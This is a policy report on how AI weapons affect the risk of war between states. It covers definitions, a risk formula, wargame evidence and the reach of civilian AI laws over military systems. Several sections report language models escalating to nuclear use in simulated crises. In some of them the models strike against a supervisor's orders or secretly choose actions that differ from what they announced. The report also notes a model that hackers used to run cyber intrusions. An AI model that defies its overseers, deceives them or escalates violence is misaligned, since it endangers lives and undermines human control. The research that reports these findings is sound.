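# Interventions that reduce interstate military risk from AI weapons

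## What are AI weapons, and what does interstate risk mean?

An AI weapon is a weapon, or a system that directs weapons, in which artificial intelligence performs a task that bears on the use of force. The AI might steer a drone after its radio link fails, identify a tank in a video feed, or draw up a list of targets for an officer to approve. Russia, Ukraine and the United States already field systems that do some of these tasks. Interstate military risk is the chance that states fight each other, weighted by the harm if they do. Proposals for reducing it range from laws on commercial AI products to treaties on weapons. Many of these would do some good, but not all of them would make war between states less likely or less destructive. Identifying the ones that would requires distinguishing between several kinds of system and several kinds of danger.

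### Four kinds of military AI

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a person. The US military uses nearly the same definition, which depends on the role of the human operator and not on how sophisticated the machine is, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The definition can therefore cover older weapons. Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find, attack and destroy enemy radars by itself since the early 1990s, and Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) describes it as a weapon that arguably met the definition three decades ago. The Harpy homes in on radar signals, which takes little that an engineer would now call AI.

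A more modern case is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition, which is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. Russia deployed it in February 2025, and it can reportedly use AI to find, choose and strike a target with no operator involved. But *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that no one has yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy on a drone and that Russia has come closest with the V2U. The same paper later says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. Whether the V2U counts as autonomous depends partly on the definition. CSIS describes a machine that takes a goal, plans its own route, navigates without GPS, finds the target and decides how to strike it. The Pentagon's definition requires only that a weapon select and engage targets on its own, and weapons that do this plainly exist.

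The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the directive that governs autonomy in American weapons, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator picks the target and the machine does the rest. The operator may also pick a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but a model of tank does not count as a group. Just Security describes one hard case, in which a brigade launches a drone swarm at a tank formation that scouts spotted twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for the tanks one by one, it is unclear whether a person has still chosen the targets.

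A weapon's category also depends on its operators' orders. The American company Anduril builds a drone, the Altius, that can carry out an entire mission alone, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. Different standing orders would put the same aircraft in the other category, and a rival couldn't tell from watching the aircraft which orders were in force.

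Decision-support systems are software that finds targets, predicts events or proposes actions, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The standard American example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System, which is used for intelligence and targeting. In March 2026 the deputy secretary of defense made it a program of record, which gives it a settled place in the defence budget. An autonomous weapon on a disputed border can open fire by itself, whereas a decision-support system can start a war only through a person who believes its output. CSIS would drop the distinction between the two, arguing that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that commands many drones. It would count any software able to select and engage targets without an operator as an autonomous weapon. That is right for software that no longer has an operator, but the distinction is worth keeping where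 an operator remains.

AI in nuclear command means AI used in the warning sensors, planning tools and communication links that support a decision to launch. Governments disclose little about it. The best-known deployed system, the Soviet Union's Perimeter, is automation that predates modern AI. It entered service in the 1980s and could pass launch orders to the missile forces if an attack had cut off the leadership. *AI and International Stability* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, explains that machine learning is poorly suited to early warning because it generally needs very large sets of past examples, and there are almost none of nuclear attacks.

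The fourth kind is AI-run cyber operations, in which AI carries out most of the steps of an intrusion into a computer network. In November 2025 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude this way against about thirty organisations. The hackers were spying, which is not a use of force. But an intruder who can copy files from a network can often disable it too, and the network may belong to an air-defence unit.

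These differences affect what a rule covers. The American directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines. The Congressional Research Service notes that there is no internationally agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The closest is a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on these systems (GGE on LAWS), which meets under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In its *Rolling text* (2025), the group provisionally accepted a description that covers weapons and components which together can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The group was still revising the draft in June 2026, according to the document list at UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. Even a fully successful treaty based on this description could leave decision-support systems, where a person approves each strike, unchanged.

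### Which danger?

Much of the debate over autonomous weapons is about who dies in a war that has already begun, rather than what might start one. About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a pre-emptive ban. The Congressional Research Service lists their ethical reasons as operational risk, accountability for wrongful killings, and the legal duties to distinguish soldiers from civilians and keep civilian harm proportionate. The US government replied in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting can hit military objectives more accurately and with less danger to bystanders. But even a drone that never hit a civilian could shoot down a neighbour's patrol aircraft in peacetime and risk starting a war.

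Interstate risk is also separate from the risks of terrorism and of losing control over AI. A rule that keeps drone-guidance software away from an armed group may save many lives without reducing the military risk between states. Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its operators did not set and they cannot stop it. This could happen even if no two states were in dispute.

These categories overlap. CNAS describes a fear, shared by some American and Chinese scholars, that AI will speed up combat until people can no longer follow it, and that minor accidents could then grow into catastrophe before anyone intervened. That loss of control is an interstate risk because it widens a war between states. *AI and International Security*, a study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute, sorts the dangers of AI to global security into miscalculation, escalation and proliferation.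 The first two bear on interstate risk almost by definition. Proliferation does so only in part, since weapons can also spread to non-state groups, such as a sect that obtains a chemical weapon.

### What a measure can aim at

The idea that enemies might cooperate on military matters took shape around 1960 among American strategists worried about nuclear war. In 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling wrote of "military collaboration with potential enemies" to make war less likely or to limit its scope and violence (reprinted as Schelling, 2005). The next year, he and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which set out three aims for arms control: to make war less likely, less destructive if it happens, and cheaper to prepare for. These aims are still the usual starting point, and the Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, calls them "canonical".

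None of this requires trust or friendship. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, the political scientist Jervis reviews arms control theory at the end of the Cold War. Its fundamental postulate, he writes, is that hostile states almost always share some interests in military policy itself. Only one side can win a war, but both can end up worse off than if they had not fought.

States and companies now have six families of measure to choose from, and the names vary from author to author.

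- Civilian AI regulation is law that binds those who develop, sell or use AI outside the armed forces. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is the leading example.
- Supply restrictions keep chips, models or services out of a military's hands, through export controls or a company's refusal to sell.
- Confidence-building measures are exchanges of information or agreed practices that lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union signed one in 1972, the Incidents at Sea Agreement.
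- Pledges are public promises about conduct with no means of enforcement. By November 2024, 58 states had endorsed an American-led declaration on responsible military use of AI, and in the same year the United States and China agreed to stress human control over nuclear command.
- Arms control is an agreement between states that limits the development, possession, deployment or use of weapons.
- Unilateral steps are what a state does with its own forces. The Pentagon's rule that senior officials must approve certain autonomous weapons before development, and again before fielding, is one.

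Other writers define the third category, confidence-building measures, more broadly. CNAS includes unilateral actions. *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures Around Artificial Intelligence* (Romansky, 2025) goes further and includes arms control and verification agreements. The narrower definition is more useful for judging results, because a promise to notify another state before a military exercise and a promise not to build a missile fail in different ways.

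### Counting the risk

Jervis distinguishes two paths to war. On one, neither side wants to fight, but each fears that the other is about to strike, and the fear itself makes striking first look sensible. Many people read 1914 this way, though historians dispute it. On the other path an aggressive state attacks because nobody has deterred it, as in 1939. A simple formula holds both:

**Expected harm per year = (n × p × q + d) × c**

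Here n is the number of encounters between rival forces in a year, p is the chance that an encounter becomes an incident, and q is the chance that an incident becomes fighting. The expected number of deliberate attacks in a year is d, and the average harm per war is c. A pre-emptive strike during a crisis counts under q, so d covers only attacks that a government chooses without a preceding incident.

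Encounters between rival forces are common. CNAS lists the India–Pakistan and China–India borders, the South China Sea, the Black Sea and Syria among the places where they regularly occur, and drones have already been involved in escalatory incidents in several such areas. The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 is the clearest example of the gap between p and q. A local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. This was a very grave incident, but it did not lead to fighting. Jervis writes that it convinced President Kennedy the situation was too dangerous to continue.

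An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. Suppose two rivals have 50 encounters a year (n = 50), one in fifty encounters becomes an incident (p = 0.02), and one in twenty incidents leads to fighting (q = 0.05). That gives one incident and 0.05 inadvertent wars a year. Adding 0.01 deliberate attacks a year (d = 0.01) brings the total to 0.06 wars a year, or one about every 17 years. If a hotline halves q, the total falls to 0.035, or one war about every 29 years. If extra deterrence halves d instead, the total falls only to 0.055. The hotline reduces the risk far more because most of the danger in this example comes from incidents. For a pair of states with few encounters and one ambitious government, extra deterrence would help more.

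Schelling and Halperin's first aim corresponds to everything inside the brackets and their second to c. The third, cheaper preparation, has no term because saving money on weapons does not itself reduce the harm of war. The savings are still a real benefit, and may be what persuades a government to negotiate.

A measure directly affects interstate military risk if it changes one of the terms through states' own forces, beliefs or behaviour in a crisis. The hotline qualifies because it changes what leaders believe and do after an incident. A law that requires companies to test commercial chatbots does not qualify. It may still change a term eventually, for instance by slowing the spread of a technique that armies later adopt, but only through its effects on firms and markets. Such indirect effects can be large, but they are harder to show because each link needs its own evidence. Supply restrictions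 such as export bans are a borderline case, and count as direct only to the extent that they change the other side's forces.

The formula could also mislead because it treats its terms as independent when they are not. Jervis observes that the remedies for the two paths to war often conflict in practice, because reassurance that calms a frightened rival may encourage an aggressive one. In the example above, the gain from halving q disappears if the same policy raises d from 0.01 to 0.035. There is a similar worry about c, because a limited attack may look safer to start if both sides are confident that a clash will stay below the nuclear level. Strategists call this the stability–instability paradox. Jervis thinks they overstate it, since leaders know they can lose control of violence once it begins.

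A single average for c also hides how much wars vary in deaths. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 99 of every 100 wars kill 10,000 people each and the other goes nuclear and kills ten million. The nuclear war accounts for about nine tenths of the expected deaths. A measure that affected only nuclear wars could therefore matter more than one that prevented half of all border skirmishes.

These estimates are all poor because wars between states are rare, navies do not publish every close pass, and nobody can rerun a crisis without a hotline to see whether the hotline mattered. For most real measures, the evidence will suggest whether they raise or lower one term of the risk, and perhaps roughly by how much, but will seldom support a number for their effect on the total risk.

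## How can AI weapons make war between states more or less likely?

AI weapons can affect every term of the risk formula, and the same weapon can raise one term while lowering another. A drone with no crew is easier to send into disputed airspace, which raises n, the number of encounters. But no one on board dies if it is shot down, which may lower q, the chance that an incident turns into fighting. Because wars between states are rare, most of the evidence on these effects comes from wargames and simulations.

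### How AI could raise the risk

The most familiar worry is that AI will leave people less time to decide whether to fight. Suppose a radar picks up aircraft heading for a border. Officers have to identify the aircraft, consult their superiors and decide whether to fire. If the other side's planning software has shortened the time between its decision to strike and the strike itself, the officers have fewer minutes for this and are less likely to discover that the aircraft are on exercise. That raises q. The speed also raises c, the harm per war, because leaders who cannot follow the fighting will struggle to stop it. CNAS expects decision aids to create the same pressure as autonomous weapons. A commander whose rival decides faster will be tempted to act on the software's advice without checking it, and automation bias, people's general tendency to defer to software, would make this worse.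 Johnson, a scholar of nuclear strategy, argues that decision-support tools are "fundamentally destabilizing" because they replace human empathy and intuition.

If both sides automate, their systems may also react to each other. For example, one navy might program its drones to jam any radar that locks on to them, and its shore batteries to hit any ship that fires. The other navy might program its ships to fire at the source of any jamming. Each rule looks defensive to the people who wrote it, but a single radar lock could set off all three within a minute. Neither navy could discover this in testing, because each keeps its rules secret. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes fears of such "flash wars". They resemble the flash crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices plunging and back up within about half an hour, except that nobody can halt two rival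 armed forces at once the way a stock exchange can halt trading. This mechanism raises q and, if the exchange of fire spreads, c.

An automated system can also raise p by starting an incident by itself, even without malfunctioning. CNAS gives the example of an order to "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", which a human captain can interpret as events unfold. When CNAS wrote this in 2021, a machine needed specific rules set before the crisis, and it would follow them even if they no longer made sense. Today's language models can interpret a vague order, but not always consistently. The rival sees only the result, so its leaders must decide whether a downed aircraft was an accident, knowing that an attacker would also call it one. If they do not believe it was an accident, q rises too.

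AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's belief that enough of its weapons would survive a surprise attack for it to strike back. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles survive mainly because they are hard to find, and AI that sifts satellite images and underwater sound could make them easier to find. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and a rival has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one. If these chances are independent, the rival has about one chance in a million of destroying them all. At 90% per launcher the chance is 12%, and at 95% it is 36%. A government that believed its rival had reached such levels might let local commanders fire the missiles, or plan to launch at the first warning. Either would raise q for nuclear war.

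The chances would not really be independent, since one wrong assumption about decoys could make the whole attack fail. But a frightened government may take these steps even if its rival's technology does not work. Russia's Status-6, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, is an extreme example of such planning. An essay on AI and deterrence from RAND, an American research organisation, describes the drone's purpose as retaliation after a first strike has destroyed the Kremlin. It would cross the ocean and steer around defences with little or no contact with anyone at home.

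All these mechanisms work through a crisis or an incident. Making force easier to use instead raises d, the number of deliberate attacks. UNIDIR (2023), the UN's disarmament research institute, warns that armed drones may lower the political threshold for using force, because the state using them thinks it is taking less risk. Some support comes from surveys and studies finding that American presidents, officials and voters are more willing to approve drone missions than crewed ones. Those studies cover remotely piloted drones, but AI could extend the effect by removing the need for a trained pilot for each aircraft.

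A state that fears its rival will field a system first may cut short its own testing, and poorly tested systems raise p. CNAS suggests that similar pressure hastened the introduction of poison gas in the First World War. Fear of falling behind may also raise d, since a government that expects AI to make its rival much stronger in five years has a reason to fight now. CNAS takes the risk of rushed testing seriously but calls talk of an AI arms race overblown. It found in 2021 that military spending on AI was modest and looked like the routine adoption of a new technology.

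### How AI could lower the risk

AI's speed can also give leaders more time to decide. If missiles are ten minutes away and officers need six minutes to assess the warning, the leader has four minutes to decide. Software that did the assessment in one minute would leave the leader nine. Hayden, Abel and colleagues (2020), who studied deterrence in space for Sandia National Laboratories, similarly argue that AI could strengthen deterrence by helping decision-makers assess threats faster and better in a crisis. The benefit depends on the software being right and on the leader using the extra minutes to think.

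Better intelligence could also prevent deliberate attacks. A surprise attack is less attractive to a government that knows its rival can watch its troops assemble. Two governments that can measure each other's strength are also less likely to disagree about who would win, and CNAS thinks this could prevent some conflicts. CNAS also gives the opposite argument, that military power is moving into software, which is harder to judge from outside than tanks or ships. But a sensor network that can spot an army massing at a border may also be able to follow missile trucks, so it could lower d and raise q together.

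The best-tested way AI weapons can make war less likely is that states tolerate losing machines more easily than losing crews. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. In 2019 Iran destroyed an American naval drone worth $130 million, and the United States responded with a cyberattack. President Trump said that a crew on board would have made "a big, big difference".

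These cases differ in many ways besides the presence of a crew, so *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested the idea with seven teams, made up of 28 people with American military experience. Each team had 30 minutes to plan a response after a fictional country shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft. Four teams, chosen at random, were told that they had lost a Predator drone. The other three were told that they had lost a similar aircraft and its crew of four. All three teams that lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the teams that lost a drone did. If the crew had made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended a strike either way, the chance of this exact split would be one in 35.

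The transcripts help explain the difference. Players who had lost a drone joked about billing Katunia for it, but they still worried about looking weak, and they chose measures such as diplomatic protests or fighter escorts for later flights. In a separate survey of 158 American officers, respondents also preferred milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had been rescued, so the result doesn't depend only on deaths.

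Lin-Greenberg's later book argues that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. They give states options that are stronger than a protest but short of an attack on people.

This is good evidence that uncrewed aircraft lower q, at least among American officers, but not that they lower the total risk. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players who expected little retaliation were more willing to shoot down a drone, which raises p. States may also fly drones where they would not send a pilot, which would raise n. If drones doubled both the number of encounters and the chance of an incident, q would have to fall to a quarter of its old value to keep the number of inadvertent wars the same, and seven games cannot show whether it would fall that far.

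These games also did not involve AI, since the Predator has a remote pilot. The restraint was a reaction to losing a machine. If an autonomous drone misidentified a patrol boat as a target and killed its sailors, the other side would be responding to deaths. In the wargame, all the teams that had lost people chose to strike.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*, by Wong and colleagues, reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in a 2020 RAND wargame. Players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to show resolve. This tactic is worrying because it convinces a rival that the force will react even if its commanders hesitate by removing the people who could stop a mistake. The study also suggests that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones. If so, the restraint Lin-Greenberg found would weaken deterrence, because an aggressor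 who expects a mild response to the loss of machines has less to fear from attacking them.

Wong and colleagues call their work exploratory. The game shows that fast machines can produce escalation that nobody planned, but not how often. To measure the effect of autonomy, researchers would have to run the same crisis many times with and without it, as Lin-Greenberg did on a small scale for drones.

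### Language models in simulated crises

Software makes it easier to run many war games. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had language models run eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear attack. The study tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination. All five models escalated at the start, even in the scenario that began without a conflict, and some runs escalated suddenly with no visible pattern. In the peaceful scenario, GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 used them in about 0.2% of their actions, and a version of GPT-4 without safety training used them in 7%.

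Those models are now obsolete, and their behaviour was easy to change. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated the peaceful scenario with a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B. Lowering the randomness of its output cut its average escalation score by 48%, and telling it to think about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model, with ten runs per setting, and even the calmer versions escalated to some extent. The result is also less reassuring than they suggest, because if fewer than 50 words of instruction can more than halve the score, a careless or aggressive instruction might raise it just as easily.

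In *Nuclear Deployed!*, Xu and colleagues (2025) ran 14,400 simulations with 12 newer models and found that stronger reasoning often increased catastrophic behaviour. Some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders (summarised in Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). Xu and colleagues designed the test to bring out such behaviour, so the results show that it can happen but not how common it would be in ordinary use.

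In the most detailed study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against each other, and against copies of themselves, in 21 simulated nuclear crises. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a chosen action with a more violent one, and only the side that had chosen it knew this was an accident.

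At least one side used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a final nuclear warning and a large but limited nuclear campaign, and the accident rule turned both into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Nuclear threats seldom worked, since opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the nuclear-level moves.

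GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference. Still, a model that passes a safety test without a deadline could behave very differently in a crisis with one.

The newest test produced less alarming results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios to eight models, five times each. About half the scenarios concerned escalation. In those, every model selected the option to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but selected the option to threaten their use in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

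This result differs from Payne's partly because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts whole games with many turns. A 2% chance of nuclear use per decision would give a 33% chance of at least one use in 20 independent decisions. That is still far below Payne's 95%, and the design of Payne's games probably explains much of the remaining gap. The games had winners and losers, and some scenarios included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. A real leader can usually postpone the decision, call an ally or accept a bad compromise.

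Jensen and colleagues also found that the models were inconsistent. A model gave the same answer in all five runs to only 43% of the escalation questions, and for 24% of them its five answers mixed nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Nuclear threats or use made up 31% of answers when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. This difference between countries may not be a fault, since real nuclear doctrines differ. But an adviser that switches between recommending a nuclear threat and recommending talks in the same situation is not much use to a government.

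None of this measures how governments behave. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), another study of models in conflict, explicitly disclaims the idea that models mirror human decision-makers or states. A model's tendencies would change the risk of war only if a government built the model into its planning and the output reached someone with influence who acted differently because of it. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. There is also no good human baseline. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers to compare with their results, although they cite an earlier US–China wargame in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts.

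The simulations are more useful as tests of one component, the model. They show that a model's advice can depend on its instructions, a deadline or chance, which is a strong reason not to rely on a single answer in a crisis. They may also help scholars look for weak points in theories of deterrence, a use that RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* recommends. They do not support an estimate of how much AI raises the chance of war.

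### What recent wars show

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was a deliberate attack rather than a response to a drone incident, so it counts under d. The war has since become the main testing ground for AI-guided drones. In March 2024, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues judged in *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* that the reported use of autonomous weapons there had not appeared to cause more retaliation than remotely piloted drones. This is weak evidence against the fear that autonomy alone provokes escalation, because each side was already retaliating for ordinary drone strikes and neither could easily tell which of the other's drones had acted autonomously. The judgement also predates Russia's deployment of the V2U. Shoker and colleagues also raise the possibility that military AI makes a war longer and more destructive without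 pushing it over any threshold, which would raise c and leave q unchanged.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 is a better test of escalation because both countries have nuclear weapons. After gunmen attacked tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir, India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there with missiles on 7 May. Both sides then sent large numbers of drones across the border, and by 10 May they were hitting each other's air bases. A ceasefire followed the same day. A 2026 paper from Perry World House, a research institute at the University of Pennsylvania, says the conflict "escalated quickly" to Indian air strikes deep inside Pakistan.

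The order of events shows that drones did not start the fighting, but their effect on what came next is harder to judge. They may have let both governments respond for two days without risking pilots, as Lin-Greenberg's work would suggest. They may instead have spread the fighting to more places and made the strikes on air bases more likely. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what each government would have done without drones. AI's role is even less certain, because a drone seen crossing a border may be following a fixed route or a pilot's commands.

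In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military commanders, and the United States joined in with crewed bombers nine days later. These attacks were also deliberate, and followed decades of dispute over Iran's nuclear programme. AI could have made attacking more attractive by finding targets faster and making success look more likely, which would raise d. This is an inference from what the software can do. To confirm it, historians would need records showing that the software's output made leaders more willing to attack.

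The records of the decisions to attack in all three wars don't show what influence AI had, if any. The clearest observed effect of uncrewed weapons on escalation is still the restraint that followed the drone shootdowns of 2015 and 2019, though neither drone was an AI weapon in any important sense.

### Is the danger overstated?

Some scholars think that attention to AI distracts from the disputes states fight over. Perry World House traces the danger of nuclear escalation to unresolved political disputes that AI did not create, between NATO and Russia, between China and the United States, and in the Middle East, South Asia and Korea. The institute also argues that armed forces absorb new technology slowly because they must first change their training, doctrine and routines. A better AI model may therefore have little effect on a border crisis a month after its release. Participants at a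 March 2026 workshop held by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) regarded the catastrophic risks of nuclear weapons as certain and comparatively well understood, and those of AI as uncertain and changing.

The recent wars support this view, at least on the causes of war. A government chose to start each of them, for reasons people could have understood before computers existed. If most future wars start the same way, measures that prevent accidents between drones will do little to reduce the number of wars.

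Accidents involving AI weapons may be dangerous even though none has yet started a war. If automated forces from rival states had met in 100 tense encounters without a war, the true chance of war per encounter could still be as high as 3%, since at that rate 100 encounters in a row would pass peacefully about one time in twenty. The real number of such encounters is unknown and may be much smaller than 100. The United States and China, whose armed forces would fight the most destructive war, have never tested their autonomous systems against each other in combat.

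Political causes such as territorial disputes largely determine how often rival forces meet and how much their governments want to fight, while AI affects what happens when they meet and how many people die if the fighting spreads. The two interact through leaders' estimates of how a war would go. A government with an old grievance may hold back because it expects a long and costly war. If AI leads it to expect a short war in which few of its own soldiers would die, it is more likely to attack, even though the grievance hasn't changed.

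## Do civilian AI laws apply to military AI?

Civilian AI laws mostly do not apply to military AI. The European Union's AI Act excludes systems that serve only military purposes, the Council of Europe's AI convention excludes national defence, and the American and Chinese rules on advanced AI place no duties on either country's armed forces. But the AI Act's exclusion depends on a system's purpose, so the same model can become exempt from the law or subject to it as its uses change.

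### The EU AI Act

The AI Act binds companies that supply AI systems in the EU ("providers") and organisations that use them ("deployers"). Its heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 2(3), reproduced online in *Article 2* by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya, excludes systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies regardless of who sells or uses the system, so it covers arms companies as well as armies. It also covers software that runs outside the EU if its results are only for a European army's use.

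The word "exclusively" does not settle how the Act treats dual-use products. They are covered in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage that courts use to interpret the law but that is not binding by itself. Under this recital, a civilian system that an army takes over leaves the Act's scope, whether or not the army modifies it. A military system falls under the Act if someone uses it for a civilian purpose, even temporarily. For example, if an army lends its drone-image software to a rescue service after a flood, the rescue service must make sure that the software complies. If a company sells one product for both military and civilian purposes from the start, the company must comply, but the Act does not restrict the army's use of the product.

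The Act's military exclusion covers AI systems but does not mention general-purpose models, the large models on which many systems run. The Act places separate duties on developers of these models, such as testing the most powerful ones for serious risks. On a plain reading, a developer that puts such a model on the European market keeps these duties even if an army later becomes a customer. But the duties concern the model in general and give regulators no authority over how the army uses it.

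EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), leaves the military exclusion unchanged but postpones most of the duties for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028.

### From shipping to targeting to border policing

Suppose a Dutch company sells a shipping firm a model that recognises vessels in camera images, and the firm uses it to log traffic near its berths. An army then hires a contractor to adapt the model to identify enemy landing craft as targets. Two years later, the contractor retrains the army's version to find people in small boats and sells it to a border police force.

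| Step | Does the AI Act apply? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells the model to the shipping firm | Yes | Few duties, because logging ships is not a high-risk use |
| The army and its contractor adapt it for targeting | No | Neither has duties under the Act for this version |
| The contractor sells it for border policing | Yes | The system is high-risk, with full duties from December 2027 |

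The Act applies at the first step but requires little. The company doesn't have to test how the model would perform in a weapon, since that is not the model's intended purpose. If the model mistakes one fishing boat in fifty for a patrol boat, the shipping firm's log will be slightly inaccurate.

The same mistake matters far more at the second step, because a strike on a neighbour's fishing boat could start a crisis. This is the step where the system could raise p, the chance that an encounter becomes an incident, and the only one where the Act requires nothing. The Act applies to the shipping firm's own copy throughout.

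At the third step, the Act applies to the system again. Its list of high-risk uses includes detecting, recognising or identifying people for border control, and Verfassungsblog, a site for legal scholarship, gives autonomous surveillance towers as an example. The contractor will have to manage risks, document its training data, keep logs and design the system so that a person can oversee it. If any of that data is classified, the contractor may have to retrain the model on other images or get the army's permission to show the classified ones to inspectors.

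The date of sale also matters. High-risk duties for border systems begin on 2 December 2027, but they do not apply to a system if the same type and design was lawfully on the market before then, unless the design later changes significantly. The original Act set a final deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities, including border police.

The border police could also take the system out of the Act again by using it only to watch for a foreign navy's landing craft and saying that this protects national security. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, an essay on the same site, argues that national security is hard to separate in practice from public security, which the Act does cover. An agency that uses one set of cameras for both will have some freedom to choose which of the two it calls its work.

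### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in Vilnius. The convention binds states rather than companies. Each state that joins must apply it to public authorities and to private firms acting for them. For other private firms, a state may either apply the convention's principles or take "other appropriate measures".

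Under Article 3 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that these activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The article excludes national defence without any such condition. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) criticises even the national security clause as a "blanket exemption". The clause's condition adds little, since states already have to obey international law.

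The convention has no counterpart to the EU's recital on dual-use systems, so its coverage depends on the activity. In the shipping example, the convention would not cover the targeting system, which is a matter of national defence. The border police are a public authority, so the convention would cover their use unless their government invoked national security.

### The United States and China

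American states have passed laws on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 applies to companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (FLOP). They must report serious safety incidents to the state, and those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish how they assess catastrophic risks. The law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and its duties don't apply where they strictly conflict with a federal contract. California had little room to cover military use, because the US Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal armed forces. A company that sells a covered model to the Pentagon generally keeps its duties under the law, but the sale doesn't extend them to the Pentagon.

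The federal framework of June 2026 does not bind developers either, at least on paper. President Trump's order of 2 June told agencies to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can show the government a powerful model before its release. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that bars reading the order as creating mandatory licensing. A classified test of a model's cyber abilities determines whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". The government may then get access to such a model as much as 30 days earlier than the developer's other trusted partners.

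According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision on which models are covered. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, so the framework gives a military agency early access to civilian models without restricting what the armed forces do with AI. The terms of access determine what the NSA could do with a model during those 30 days. They include protections for confidentiality, intellectual property and use, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

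China's main rules on generative AI, the Interim Measures of 2023, apply to services that produce text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers are responsible for their content and training data, and those whose services can influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment. The rules don't apply to companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public.

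The Interim Measures therefore need no military exemption. A company must follow them for a public chatbot, but not for a version of the same model that it builds for the People's Liberation Army. If the army's version later became a public service, the rules would apply from then on. Other Chinese laws leave the protection of military networks and data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces.

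### Why governments exempt their armed forces

The EU's AI Act excludes military AI partly because the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state and put common defence policy in a separate chapter. The Act rests mainly on the EU's power to regulate its internal market, which is a weak basis for rules on weapons. The Council of Europe has even less authority over defence, since its 1949 founding statute excludes national defence from its work. The European Commission (2025) gives this as the reason the Council of Europe's AI convention leaves defence out.

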